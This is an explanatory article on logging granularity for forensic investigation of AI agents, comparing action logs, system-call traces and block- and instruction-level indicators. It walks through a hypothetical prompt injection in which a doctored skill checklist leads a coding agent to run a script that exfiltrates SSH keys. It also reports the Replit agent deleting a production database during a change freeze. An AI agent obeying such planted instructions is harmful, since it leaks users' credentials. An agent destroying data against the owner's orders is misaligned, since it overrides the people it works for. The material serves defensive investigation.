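# How detailed AI agent logs must be to investigate misuse: block-level and instruction-level indicators of compromise

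## Indicators of compromise and levels of detail in a log

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and ordinary software carries them out and returns the results to the model. Agents often run with the full permissions of the person using them, so an agent that goes wrong can delete files, send payments or give away passwords. An agent is misused when the person directing it intends the harm, and subverted when someone else causes the harm by inserting instructions into the material it reads or altering one of its components. Investigators usually arrive after the event and depend on whatever the agent's operator chose to record. The practical question is whether one log entry per action is enough, or whether investigators need finer traces of what happened inside and behind each action. A similar question arose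 earlier in computer forensics, about programs and machine instructions, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that is asked to find made-up references in a bibliography. The agent can use a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that agents load when a task calls for them. An attacker has added one line to the skill's checklist, an instruction to refresh a metadata cache by running sync_cache.sh before reporting. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys (files that let anyone who has them log in to other machines) to an outside server. It then runs the expected reference check, so nothing looks out of place.

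An action log has one entry per action, usually a tool call with its arguments and result. Here the entry shows that the agent ran sync_cache.sh and that the script finished without an error. Real action logs hold a little more. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, lists a tool name, call identifier, arguments, output, error flag and timestamp, sometimes with a duration and exit code. An entry can have all of these fields and still contain no trace of a key.

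A system-level trace records the system calls and network connections that an action triggers, including those made by any programs it starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, such as a request to open a file or connect to a host. The theft is plain in this trace because curl, a standard file-transfer program, opens the file id_rsa in the user's key folder and then connects to drop.example.net.

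A model-level trace records the prompts, retrieved content and written reasoning that went into and came out of the model. It would contain the doctored checklist, so it would show that the order to run the script came from the skill folder and not from the user. It would contain nothing about the keys unless the agent printed the script before running it. Part of the trace may be unreadable, since Bühler and colleagues point out that some model providers return the reasoning encrypted.

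### Indicators of compromise

An indicator of compromise is an observable sign in recorded data that someone has attacked a system or taken it over. Paine et al. (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise*, a guide published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 9424, arrange the common types in a "Pyramid of Pain", ordered by how hard each one is for an attacker to change. Hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents, are at the bottom. A hash identifies one exact file with practically no false positives, and defenders can easily load hashes into a scanner. But an attacker who recompiles the program, or makes any trivial change to the file, gets a new hash. The next levels up are IP addresses, then domain names, then the marks an attack leaves on a network or machine, such as the intervals at which a malicious program contacts its controller. The attacker's tools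 are near the top, and the attacker's methods are at the top.

Attackers find it painful to change their methods, so an indicator based on methods lasts. Defenders need a lot of work to establish those methods, though, and harmless software often behaves in similar ways. False positives therefore tend to rise towards the top of the pyramid, and the people reading the alerts need more training. Paine et al. treat the ordering as a general tendency and call for research into exactly how pain, fragility and precision trade off.

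The stolen-key script offers indicators at several levels. Its hash identifies the file exactly but stops matching once the attacker adds a blank line. The domain drop.example.net is useful until the attacker registers another. "A program reads a private key and then contacts a host that the task doesn't need" describes the method, which an attacker who wants the keys will struggle to avoid. But a legitimate deployment script may also read a key and contact a host, so someone has to tell the two apart. Paine et al. suggest combining weak indicators, because two vague signs seen together can justify more confidence than either alone. They also stress context. A remote administration tool is routine when support staff use it during working hours, but worth checking when it appears on another employee's machine at night.

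A log's granularity, the size of the smallest event it records separately, is distinct from an indicator's height in the pyramid. A hash is at the bottom even though it covers a whole file. The key-theft method is at the top, and checking for it requires a record at least as fine as individual system calls. A finer log can therefore make more robust indicators available, but these often produce more false alarms.

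### Detection, identification and the investigator's three questions

Defenders use indicators at two times. Detection happens during an attack and can still prevent harm. Identification happens afterwards, when an investigator searches stored records for signs of a compromise that may have gone unnoticed for months. The investigator has hindsight, including indicators that other victims have since discovered, so Paine et al. recommend checking old logs against newly acquired indicators. This works, they note, only if the operator has kept the data for long enough and the attacker has not tampered with it. They also explain that if a malicious program holds its controller's address only in memory, recovering the address may require a copy of that memory, which an investigator who arrives a month later will not have.

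Intrusions are hard to identify without an alert to start from. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that investigate break-ins, gave 23 language models disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines, along with a security product's alerts and scan results. The models reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed, but struggled to find intrusions on the disk that had raised no alert. No model found and repaired all the problems on any of the ten machines. A snapshot holds only what is left on the disk at the end, so it is a poorer record than a trace made as events happened.

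An investigator of an agent incident must determine whether there was a compromise, what caused it, and what it affected. Incident-response practice already separates these questions to some degree. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), has responders first detect an incident and sort it by severity and "blast radius", and analyze its root causes in a later phase.

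It is hard to establish that an agent was compromised, because agents often do damage without an attacker. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collected public reports of agent incidents and found 72 with real-world harm. In 62 of them there was no attacker, and the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for instance, the coding agent of the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database during a period when the customer had forbidden changes. These counts cover only incidents that reached the press or a company blog. Silent thefts like the sync_cache.sh one are the least likely to be reported, so the true share of attacks may well be higher. Still, a deleted database in an action log proves harm but is very weak evidence that someone subverted the agent.

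Investigators often cannot determine the cause from an action log either. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that, without traces of the agent's decisions, investigators can hardly tell prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in text that the agent reads) from harmful error after the fact. The paper presents this as an engineering principle, not a measured result, but the stolen-key example supports it, since only the model-level trace contains the line that sent the agent to the script.

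Investigators can work around missing logs by rebuilding the incident. Wang and colleagues rebuilt reported incidents offline, made a second version of each that lacked only the suspected cause, and ran current models on both. In the rebuilt Replit incident, where the tests used the production database, the models wiped that database in about half of the sessions. The production data survived in all 15 sessions where the tests used a separate temporary database. This is good evidence that a shared database can produce such an accident, but it can't establish what the original agent read or wrote during the incident.

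To determine what the compromise affected, an investigator mostly has to examine files, machines and accounts. For the stolen keys, the investigator needs to know which keys were taken, where they were sent, and what else the script accessed or changed, but the action log contains none of this information.

### Levels of detail

Computer forensics works with records at several levels of detail, the two finest of which concern machine code. An instruction-level indicator is a sign of compromise computed from individual instructions or the data they read or write. A block-level indicator is computed from features of basic blocks, such as their order or length. A basic block is a run of machine instructions with one entry and one exit, so normally all of it executes or none does. The table compares these two levels with the coarser ones, using the stolen-key script as the example.

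| Level | One entry covers | In the stolen-key example | What the entry lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | One machine instruction, possibly with the data it touches | Each step by which curl reads and sends the key | Any link to a file name or to an agent's action, unless an analyst reconstructs it |
| Basic block | A run of instructions that execute together | The order in which parts of curl's code ran | The data values inside the block |
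| System call | One request to the operating system | curl opens id_rsa; curl connects to drop.example.net | The computation between requests, and the tool call behind them |
| Action | One tool call with its arguments and result | sync_cache.sh ran and finished without error | Everything the script did |
| Session summary | A whole run | The agent checked the bibliography and reported | Individual events and their order |

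What a log reveals depends on where the activity is recorded as well as on the size of each entry. Bühler and colleagues summarize each agent run by counting the commands, files and hosts involved. By the table's measure, this is the coarsest kind of record. But they compute it from system calls, so a summary of the stolen-key run would include both id_rsa and drop.example.net, which the more detailed action log lacks. In a harmless run of the same bibliography task, the agent wrote a few lines of code to look up seven titles in Crossref, a register of publications. The action log has one entry for that code, while the system calls show 35 connections.

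### Finer detail about an agent runs in two directions

In a conventional program, blocks are made up of instructions, and those instructions produce the system calls, so an investigator who wants more detail can look at a lower level. With an agent, an investigator can trace an action in two directions, down to the processes, files and connections on the system, and back to the text that led the model to take the action. Lower-level detail does not help with the second. A complete record of every instruction that curl executed would contain no trace of the checklist line that made the agent start it, and the model itself typically runs on a provider's servers, out of reach of any recorder on the user's machine. No experiment appears to have compared block-level with instruction-level indicators on AI agents, so lessons from machine code apply to agents only by analogy, and the analogy is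 weak when tracing an action back to the text that led to it.

According to *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026), logs made inside the agent's software can miss effects that occur below it, while operating system records capture those effects but can fail to identify the agent or tool call responsible. The operating system's records don't distinguish a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) from its parent if they share a process, or two agents if they issue commands through the same program. An entry in the action log also doesn't prove that anything happened, since a command that the agent announced may never have run.

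Joining the records by time may work on a quiet machine, but when several agents run at once it can attach an effect to the wrong one. Wong and Chen argue that for accountability, a false attribution can do more damage than an "unknown", so their software links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits. Their tests confirmed that this rule still fails when the recorder misses the process responsible and a single unrelated process fits.

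*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) is a logging package whose scheme covers both directions and sorts log entries into three kinds.

- Operational records cover calls to the agent's own methods, with arguments, results and timing. The package wraps each method so that a call produces one entry when it starts and another when it completes or fails.
- Cognitive records cover prompts, the model's answers, and whatever reasoning or plans the package can extract from those answers by looking for markers in the text.
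- Contextual records cover exchanges with the outside, such as web requests, database queries, cache lookups and file operations.

Entries that belong together share a trace identifier, and each step has its own span identifier, so a reader can follow a database query back to the method call it happened in and to the reasoning before it. Operational records correspond roughly to an action log, and cognitive records to a model-level trace. Contextual records partly overlap with a system-level trace, but the package obtains them by patching common programming libraries inside the agent's own process. A shell script that starts curl uses none of those libraries, so in the stolen-key example the theft would probably be missing from the contextual records too. AlSayyad and colleagues report no detection experiment. Their three categories are useful for describing logs, but a log that contains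 all three may still be incomplete.

### Why more detail cannot hurt in theory

One simple argument for recording as much as possible is that, at any tolerable rate of false positives (harmless runs flagged), the best test on a fine log misses no more compromises than the best test on a coarse log derived from it. Call the fine log *F* and the coarse log *C*, and suppose that a fixed rule *g*, such as "keep the tool calls and delete everything else", turns *F* into *C*, so that *C = g(F)*. A test *t* reads *C* and either flags the run or doesn't. Anyone who has the fine log can apply *g* and then *t*. The combined test *t(g(F))* flags exactly the same runs, so it has the same rates of false positives and false negatives (compromises missed). Every pair of error rates attainable with the coarse log is therefore attainable with the fine one.

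*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) puts the idea in general form. It calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first. The paper proves that this holds whenever the result of the first can be used to simulate the result of the second, using random draws if necessary, without knowing which hypothesis is true. With two hypotheses, such as "subverted" and "not subverted", the converse also holds, so a log that is at least as good as another for every decision can be used to simulate the other. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) adds that with two hypotheses the comparison depends only on false positives and false negatives.

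The argument depends on the rule *g*, which often doesn't exist for agents. No rule turns a system-level trace into an action log, because different tool calls can trigger the same system calls, and a command that never ran appears in the action log but not in the trace. Replacing the action log with a system-level trace may therefore lose information. Adding the trace to the action log loses none, provided that the recording doesn't disturb the run, which heavy tracing can do by slowing the machine. The added detail may still not help an investigation, since it only takes up storage if it has no bearing on whether a run was subverted.

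### Why an investigator with limited hours can still do worse

Blackwell's result concerns the best attainable test, but investigators have to use whatever test is available, and someone has to look into everything it flags.

The standard warning about this dates from 2000. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. Write *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm is real is

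*P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I)]*

With these numbers *P(I)* is 0.00002, so harmless records far outnumber the others. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson concludes that intrusion detection is limited more by the ability to suppress false alarms than by the ability to recognise attacks, since a security officer who meets mostly false alarms soon ignores all of them. The evidence that people ignore such alarms came from power stations and paper mills; no one had run experiments on security staff at the time. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted two decades later.

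At the same false-positive rate, a detector that judges smaller units of a log raises more false alarms. Suppose the rate is 1 in 100,000 and the detector judges records in groups of ten. It makes 100,000 judgments a day and raises one false alarm. If it judges each record separately, it makes 1,000,000 judgments and raises ten false alarms, but there are still only two intrusions to find. Axelsson calls the choice of what to judge the "unit of analysis problem" and leaves it open.

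In this invented example, each agent run gets a single verdict for simplicity. An operator has recorded 10,000 runs, 10 of which were subverted. A coarse test on the action log catches 70% of the subverted runs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A finer test on system-level traces catches 95% of the subverted runs and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. A reviewer takes half an hour to check each flagged run and always judges it correctly.

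| Expected result | Coarse test | Fine test |
|---|---|---|
| Subverted runs flagged, of 10 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Subverted runs missed | 3 | 0.5 |
| False alarms, of 9,990 harmless runs | 99.9 | 499.5 |
| Flags to review | 106.9 | 509 |
| Hours of review | 53.5 | 254.5 |
| Share of flags that are real | 6.5% | 1.9% |

If the operator can pay for every hour of review, the fine test is better because it finds 2.5 more subverted runs. Finding them takes 201 more hours, or about 80 hours each, which is reasonable if one of those runs leaked a bank's credentials but excessive if it misfiled a calendar entry. An investigator with only one 40-hour working week can do 80 reviews. Taking flags in random order, the investigator can expect to find 5.2 subverted runs with the coarse test and 1.5 with the fine one. The fine test doesn't catch up until around 188 hours.

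This is consistent with Blackwell's result, because the investigator with the fine log could have run the coarse test on it, provided the log includes the action entries, and could probably have found a better test than either. Ranking the flags so that the 80 reviews go to the most suspicious cases would help a good deal. Faster reviews would also help. An alert that names the program, the key file and the outside host may take far less than half an hour to settle, and at about six minutes per flag the fine test would take no more hours than the coarse one.

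The operator can also run the two tests in sequence, applying the fine test only to runs that the coarse test has flagged. If their errors were independent, which is optimistic for two tests on the same runs, this would leave about 6.7 subverted runs and 5 false alarms, with under six hours of review in all. It would also miss 3.3 of the 10 subverted runs, against 0.5 for the fine test alone. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) uses a similar arrangement on logs with AgentTrace's three kinds of record. Fixed rules check each pending action, and a language model reads only the doubtful ones. The paper evaluates the result by true positives, false positives and the cost of the model's reading. Running the tests in sequence reduces review time but not the amount of recording, because the operator must store the fine trace of every run before knowing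 which ones will matter.

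## Hijacked programs: signs in single instructions and in blocks of instructions

Many indicators defined on single instructions or basic blocks come from research on detecting attackers who take over a running program by making it reuse its own code. Attackers used to have an easier method, which was to place their own instructions in the program's memory and get the processor to run them. Operating systems now block most such attempts with Data Execution Prevention, which marks memory that holds data as non-executable. The program's own code has to stay executable, so attackers began reusing it instead.

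Return-oriented programming (ROP) exploits the way functions return. When a program calls a function, the call instruction stores the address of the instruction after it on the stack, an area of memory for temporary data. At the end of the function, a return instruction jumps to the stored address. If the program copies an input into a space too small for it, the excess can overwrite that address, and whoever supplied the input then controls where the program jumps. In ROP, the attacker supplies a list of addresses. Each points to a gadget, a short fragment of existing code that ends in a return instruction, and each return starts the next gadget.

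An investigator who searches the machine afterwards may find no foreign program. Hashes of the program and its libraries match the genuine versions because the attacker changed neither. The attacker supplies a list of addresses inside some input, such as a document or a network request, and the copy of that list in memory is lost when the program ends. Defenders measure the order in which instructions run, because the instructions are all legitimate and only their order is abnormal.

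### Three indicators from one experiment

Ammari, Calvet and Fernandez (2020), in *The never ending war in the stack and the reincarnation of ROP*, proposed three indicators of compromise for these attacks. They measured the indicators with Pin, an Intel tool that inserts measuring code into a program as it runs. Pin can observe every instruction, but it slows the program considerably. They had also considered a branch recorder built into Intel processors, which barely slows the program but keeps only the last 16 branches.

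The first indicator is the balance of calls and returns. A function starts with a call and ends with a return, so a program should never have executed more returns than calls. Gadgets end in returns that have no matching call, so during an attack the returns eventually outnumber the calls. The tool counted calls and returns for each thread (a sequence of instructions that a program runs alongside others) and raised an alarm when returns exceeded calls.

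Another indicator is the number of instructions before each return. An ordinary function needs several instructions to set up and clear its part of the stack, while a gadget typically has only three to five in total. The tool counted the instructions before each return, resetting the count at any other type of branch. It raised an alarm after three consecutive counts of five or fewer.

The last indicator is the movement of the instruction pointer, the processor register that holds the address of the next instruction. Compiled programs tend to revisit the same addresses and their neighbours. A chain of gadgets jumps between scattered fragments, so its addresses should follow a different pattern. To track this, the tool saved the address of every instruction.

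Ammari and colleagues ran 730 attacks against a vulnerable program and, for comparison, 270 harmless runs of standard Linux commands.

| Indicator | What the tool recorded | Level | Attacks missed, of 730 | Harmless runs flagged, of 270 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of returns and calls | Two running totals per thread | Instruction | 0 | 3 |
| Instructions before each return | Length of each unbroken run of instructions ending in a return | Block | 0 | 5 |
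| Movement of the instruction pointer | Address of every instruction | Instruction | No automatic test | No automatic test |

The pointer indicator failed because nobody had specified which movements should count as suspicious. Without a rule to test, the idea remains more untested than refuted. The researchers plotted some traces and compared them by eye. In the attack they discuss, the plot departs from the harmless one at about the 7,000th instruction. Most of the visible difference, up to about the 42,000th instruction, is a tight loop in which the program copies the oversized input. The gadget chain is a small scatter of points near the 43,000th. A detector trained on such plots might well learn to recognise long copying loops, which harmless programs also have.

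The perfect detection rates for the other two warrant considerable caution. A script produced the 730 attacks by swapping gadgets in existing chains for equivalent ones, so they all perform the same computation. The only target was a small program written in the laboratory. Ammari and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The same experiment, with the same counts, appears in Ammari's master's thesis, *Defeating Code-Reuse Attacks with Binary Instrumentation* (2018), so the two publications amount to one test.

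The reported accuracies of 99.7% and 99.5% come from a sample in which nearly three quarters of the runs were attacks. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs with 10 compromises, a detector that flags 3 harmless runs in 270 would raise about 111 false alarms. Even if it caught all ten compromises, only about 8% of its alarms would be real. The researchers did not establish what caused the false alarms, but they suggest that some programs jump to the start of a function without a call, which leaves an unmatched return. They suspect that small recursive loops caused the short counts. A program that finishes several nested functions in quick succession could plausibly produce the same pattern, since each function may have only an instruction or two left to run.

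The balance of calls and returns can also miss attacks. When an error handler makes a program abandon a function midway, the call to that function has no matching return. If these unmatched calls outnumber the gadgets in the chain, returns never outnumber calls. Ordinary nesting has the same effect. If a program is twelve functions deep when the attack begins, calls are ahead by twelve, and a chain of eight gadgets adds only eight returns.

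A shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses, avoids this problem. The defender checks each return against this copy and can detect the first diverted return, however deeply the function calls are nested. But a legitimate program that leaves functions in unusual ways can still trigger a false alarm.

Ammari and colleagues call all three signs indicators of compromise but don't sort them by level. They use "instruction level" and "basic block level" only to describe measuring tools such as Pin. The levels in the table are based on how the researchers compute each sign. The instruction count restarts at every branch, so its value at a return is in effect the length of the basic block ending in that return. This makes it a block-level indicator, even though the tool had to track every instruction to compute it.

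### Thresholds on block length

*ROPocop* (Follner and Bodden, 2015), a detector tested on real-world attacks, also uses block length, which it combines with runs of indirect branches. An indirect branch, such as a return, is one whose destination the program looks up while running. Every gadget ends in an indirect branch, and attackers prefer short gadgets because longer ones tend to disturb registers or memory that the attack needs. An attack should therefore produce many indirect branches in a row, with very short blocks between them.

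Follner and Bodden measured 34 normal programs, including Microsoft Word, Adobe Reader and the VLC media player. Only eight executed 15 or more indirect branches in a row, and the longest run was 47, in Word. The average block length, taken over ten blocks at a time, never fell below 2.33 instructions. Longer runs tended to have longer blocks, so the detector's default rule sets the minimum average in bands, lower for short runs and higher for long ones.

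| Indirect branches in a row | Condition for an alarm |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 15 | None, because the detector hasn't started averaging |
| 15 to 35 | Average block length of 2.25 instructions or fewer |
| 36 to 50 | Average block length of 4 instructions or fewer |
| More than 50 | Any block length |

Follner and Bodden tried the rule on 11 published attacks, and it detected ten. Of those ten, five had too many indirect branches in a row, three had blocks that were too short, and two had both. One of the ten, an attack on Adobe Reader, had more than 9,000 consecutive returns. They judged it from another team's published analysis because the infected file wasn't available.

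The false negative came from a threshold. The detector waits for 15 branches before it computes an average, and that attack used only 13 gadgets. The gadgets averaged 2.2 instructions, which was short enough to raise an alarm. Follner and Bodden had added the waiting period to avoid false alarms from brief runs of short blocks in harmless programs. A second component of ROPocop caught the attack. It checks after each indirect branch that the program is still executing code from a loaded program or library file. This check suits most attacks of the time, which used gadgets only to prepare for running injected code. The Adobe Reader attack never left the program's own code, so the second component missed it, and ROPocop needed both components to catch all 11 attacks.

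The detector raised no false alarms on the tested programs, but Follner and Bodden chose the default thresholds after measuring these programs, so that they would pass. This makes the result weaker evidence that the detector would avoid false alarms on other programs. The lowest harmless average was 2.33 instructions per block, close to the alarm level of 2.25. Over 15 blocks, that is a difference of about one instruction in total. Follner and Bodden accept that a program outside the sample could easily cause a false alarm, and they recommend first running the detector in a learning mode to set thresholds for each program.

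Tuning a detector to reduce false positives can make it miss more attacks, and tuning it to catch more attacks can raise false positives. An earlier detector required four gadgets in a row, a number its developers had found by experiment. According to *ROPNN* (2018), which describes a neural network for recognising gadget chains, later researchers found harmless data that forms chains of up to six gadgets, while real attacks don't need long chains. *A survey of Hardware-based Control Flow Integrity (CFI)* (2017) reports that false positives usually rise when a detector accepts longer fragments as gadgets or requires fewer of them in a row, and that identical settings can produce different numbers of false positives in different programs. *Size Does Matter* (Göktaş, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2014) analysed the problem in detail and concluded that the right values are difficult to determine.

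Axelsson's unit of analysis problem also makes published error rates hard to compare. The network in *ROPNN* has a false-positive rate of 0.01%, against 0.8% for an older statistical detector, but the 0.01% is a share of candidate gadget chains, which are far fewer than program inputs.

### Recovering instructions from blocks

If code doesn't change while it runs, an investigator who has the program file can work out from the order of the blocks which instructions ran and in what order. The main argument for recording every instruction seems to be that a block trace leaves out what happened inside each block, but for such code that is mostly untrue.

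A simple example is a three-block function that copies an input of *n* bytes into a buffer, one byte at a time.

| Block | Instructions |
|---|---|
| A | A1: set *i* to 0. A2: load *n*. A3: if *n* is 0, jump to C. |
| B | B1: copy byte *i* of the input to the buffer. B2: add 1 to *i*. B3: if *i* is less than *n*, jump back to B. |
| C | C1: clear a temporary value. C2: return. |

Suppose the trace is A, B, B, B, C, where blocks A and B have three instructions each and C has two. The full sequence is A1, A2, A3, then B1, B2, B3 three times, then C1, C2. No other sequence fits the trace, so its five entries determine all 14 instructions.

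The log can be smaller still, because each conditional jump has only two possible outcomes. The recorder can store a 1 when the program takes the jump and a 0 when it doesn't. For this run it would store 0 at A3, then 1, 1 and 0 at B3. The return at C2 could lead anywhere, so the recorder has to store its destination in full. Those four bits and that address are enough to rebuild the whole run.

The bytes that the function copied cannot be recovered from this log, but the path limits what the data could have been. Three passes through B mean that *n* was 3. If the buffer holds only two bytes, the third pass wrote past its end. If the return then led somewhere other than the instruction after the call, someone diverted it. The investigator would know that an overflow happened, where it happened and where control went next, without seeing any of the input.

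All three of Ammari's indicators could come from such a block trace. Calls and returns end blocks, and the program file gives the length of each block, so the list of blocks can be expanded into the address of every instruction. Because fixed rules convert the block trace into the instruction trace and back, Blackwell's argument implies that the best test on one has the same error rates as the best test on the other. Recording each instruction adds information only when the record also includes data values, as in tools that follow data from one instruction to the next.

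To recover single instructions from a trace of blocks, the investigator needs the exact versions of the program and its libraries, and the location in memory where each was loaded. If the program generates code as it runs, as web browsers do, the investigator also needs a saved copy of that code. An error or interrupt can stop a block partway through, so the recorder has to log those events. Some Intel processor instructions repeat internally, for instance to copy a string, and the trace doesn't show how many times.

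### Root causes from block traces

*ARCUS* (Yagemann, Pruett and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of recovery to find the programming error behind an attack. Monitors usually detect an attack by its symptoms, such as a program starting an unexpected command shell, and the error that let the attacker in may have occurred much earlier in the run. ARCUS records the run with Intel Processor Trace, a processor feature that stores one bit for each conditional branch and a full address for each indirect one. A component in the operating system's kernel saves a snapshot of the program's memory at the start and keeps the trace where ordinary programs can't alter it. When a monitor raises an alarm, the component sends the snapshot and trace to a separate machine for analysis.

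The analysis deals with the missing data by treating every input that an attacker could control as an unknown, like *x* in algebra. It then follows the recorded path block by block and notes what each branch implies about the unknowns. This technique is called symbolic execution. With a trace, it has to follow only the recorded path, whereas it ordinarily has to explore every path a program might take, and the number of paths quickly becomes unmanageable.

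One test case was ntpq, a program for querying time servers. It copies a host name into a 256-character buffer until it reaches a closing bracket, without checking the length. In the recorded attack, the copying loop ran 312 times. ARCUS followed the loop until the stored return address depended on the unknown input, meaning the attacker could choose where the program went. It then searched backwards for the block that had overwritten the address and the branch that controlled the loop. Finally, it determined that the address would have stayed intact if a bracket among the first 257 characters had ended the loop sooner, and it recommended checking for one. About 200,000 blocks separated the error from the monitor's alarm in this trace.

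Yagemann and colleagues tested ARCUS on 27 attacks against known vulnerabilities in 20 real programs. ARCUS located all 27 vulnerabilities and found four more that had not been publicly catalogued. Developers had published fixes for 19 of the 31. ARCUS's report agreed with the fix in 18 cases, and in the remaining case the developers had corrected the same problem in a different function. The traces averaged about 4.6 million blocks, mostly because of two traces of the image editor GIMP. The median trace had about 132,000 blocks.

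ARCUS produced no false positives and no false negatives on more than 9,000 small test programs, with and without planted errors. This accuracy depended on combining methods. In 810 overflow attacks, a check for a diverted program missed 120 when used alone, and a check for numbers too large for their storage missed 480, but together they caught all 810. Outside these tests, ARCUS produced one false positive, in the image library libpng, where it flagged a value that a later check in the program made harmless.

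As the four extra vulnerabilities show, ARCUS can report an error that the attacker never used, because it considers all the data that could have followed the recorded path. Such a report is evidence of a weakness, but an investigator would still need the monitor's alarm or some other sign to show that anyone had exploited it.

Recording slowed the programs in a standard set of processor benchmarks by 7.2% on average, and a few by more than 25%. ROPocop made the same benchmarks take about 2.4 times as long. The computers and operating systems differed, and ROPocop analyses the program while it runs, but the gap is large enough to suggest that block traces slow programs relatively little when the processor produces them and the analysis waits until later.

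Storage is a tighter limit. A web server produced up to 1.6 megabytes of trace per request, so 100 gigabytes held the last 64,000 requests. A server handling ten requests a second would start overwriting its oldest traces in under two hours. ARCUS therefore works well when a monitor raises an alarm promptly, but would be of little use if someone discovered the intrusion a month later.

### Control-flow attestation: one hash or a full log

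The small computers inside sensors, pumps and vehicles usually can't store snapshots or long traces. Their owners can use remote attestation, in which a device sends cryptographic proof of the code installed on it. A device hijacked through code reuse still passes this check, because the attack doesn't alter the installed code. Control-flow attestation adds proof of the path the program took. A protected part of the device records the destination of each branch, combines the record with a fresh challenge from the owner's server, and authenticates the result with a key that the rest of the software can't read.

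Designs differ in what they send. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, compared the options from the point of view of the server that has to interpret the evidence. Early designs sent a single hash. The device combines each branch destination *dᵢ* with the previous hash and hashes the result:

*Hᵢ = hash(dᵢ ⊕ Hᵢ₋₁)*

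Here ⊕ combines two values bit by bit. The final hash is short however long the program ran, and changing any destination changes the hash. The server can compare it with the hashes of permitted paths, and if none matches, the program took a path that was not permitted.

Finding where a path went wrong from its hash alone is practically impossible. The server would have to guess the whole path and compute its hash, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of branches. Forty successive two-way branches allow about a trillion paths. An attacker's path is even harder to guess because it includes jumps that the program's own structure doesn't contain. For the copying function above, a hash would show that A, B, B, B, C followed by a diverted return was not permitted, but not whether the loop or the return was at fault.

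Some designs log jumps and calls in full and hash only the returns. A mismatched hash shows that some return went to the wrong destination, but the hash doesn't preserve individual destinations, so the server can't tell which return it was or interpret the jumps recorded after it. Caulfield and colleagues conclude that only a full log of destinations supports a search for the cause.

The paper's tool, SABRE, works from a full log and the program file, without source code or a memory snapshot. It checks the log against the program's permitted paths, keeping a shadow stack, until it reaches a transfer that doesn't fit. In one example, this is the 17th entry, a return to the wrong address. SABRE looks up which function contains that return and finds the latest call to it, at the 8th entry. The stored address must have changed between those two points, so only ten entries need close study. SABRE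 then symbolically executes the instructions in those entries, tracking the location where the return address was stored, and reports the instruction that overwrote it.

SABRE also classifies the error. If the program was using memory it had already released, SABRE reports a use-after-free. If the overwriting instruction is in a loop, it reports a buffer overflow. It then writes a patch and repeats the analysis to check whether the patch stops the corruption.

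Caulfield and colleagues ran SABRE on benchmark programs for two types of small processor. Checking a log took 1 to 35 milliseconds, and the symbolic step took about 1 to 20 seconds. Because they could find few reproducible attacks on such devices, they planted the errors themselves, always in the last function that the main program called. The longest stretch SABRE had to analyse was 7,750 instructions. The results show that the method is workable and fast, but not how often it would fail on real attacks.

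A correct path also doesn't rule out an attack. An attacker can sometimes make a program do harm along a permitted path by changing only data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Yagemann and colleagues say that ARCUS can't handle all such attacks.

This limit is severe for AI agents. In the stolen-key example, nobody hijacked a program. The shell ran a script and curl sent a file, both working as their developers intended. Every return matched its call, block lengths were normal, and a full branch log of curl would pass verification. The indicators in this research would help with an agent only if the attacker had exploited a memory error in software the agent uses, such as a browser or a document converter.

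### The cost of delivering the log

A compromised device can withhold the full log from the investigator. The owner would notice that the log was missing and suspect a compromise, but would have no record of how it happened. Newer designs therefore guarantee delivery. When the log fills up, protected hardware takes control of the device, sends the log and pauses the application until the server confirms receipt.

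*Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (Lengert, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2026) measured how much the waiting lengthens run times. It tested four applications, including a medical syringe pump and a small rover, over a connection with a round-trip time of a tenth of a second. The baseline was a device that records its path but doesn't guarantee delivery, so the increases come from guaranteeing delivery alone. An earlier design, ACFA, lengthened run times by 49% to 71%. The paper's own design, CARAMEL, divides the log into two halves so that the application can fill one while the hardware sends the other. It lengthened run times by 25% to 41% with the same two kilobytes of log memory as ACFA, and by 16% to 23% with four kilobytes.

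Recording adds its own overhead, which depends on the program. *Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (2026) links this overhead to the number of branch destinations the device has to log. That number is high for a Python interpreter or a chess engine, which branch indirectly all the time, and low for numerical programs that spend most of their time in simple loops. *HPCCFA* (2026) describes a design that checks the path on the machine that runs the program. This could avoid waiting for a distant server, but a later investigator would depend on whatever that machine had kept.

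CARAMEL can't remove the wait entirely. If an attacker blocks the network and both halves of the log fill up, the hardware stops the application until the server responds. This preserves the log, but the device does nothing else while it waits. That may be acceptable for a temperature sensor, but it is much harder to accept for a syringe pump.

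## System-call logs compared with instruction-level tracing

In the stolen-key example, no program left its normal execution path, so the investigator has to trace which file went to which host and what started the transfer. A system-call log helps because it records when a program reads and sends data, but it omits what the program does with the data in between. Several research groups have measured how badly this gap misleads investigators and how much extra work it takes to record the missing steps.

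### Provenance graphs

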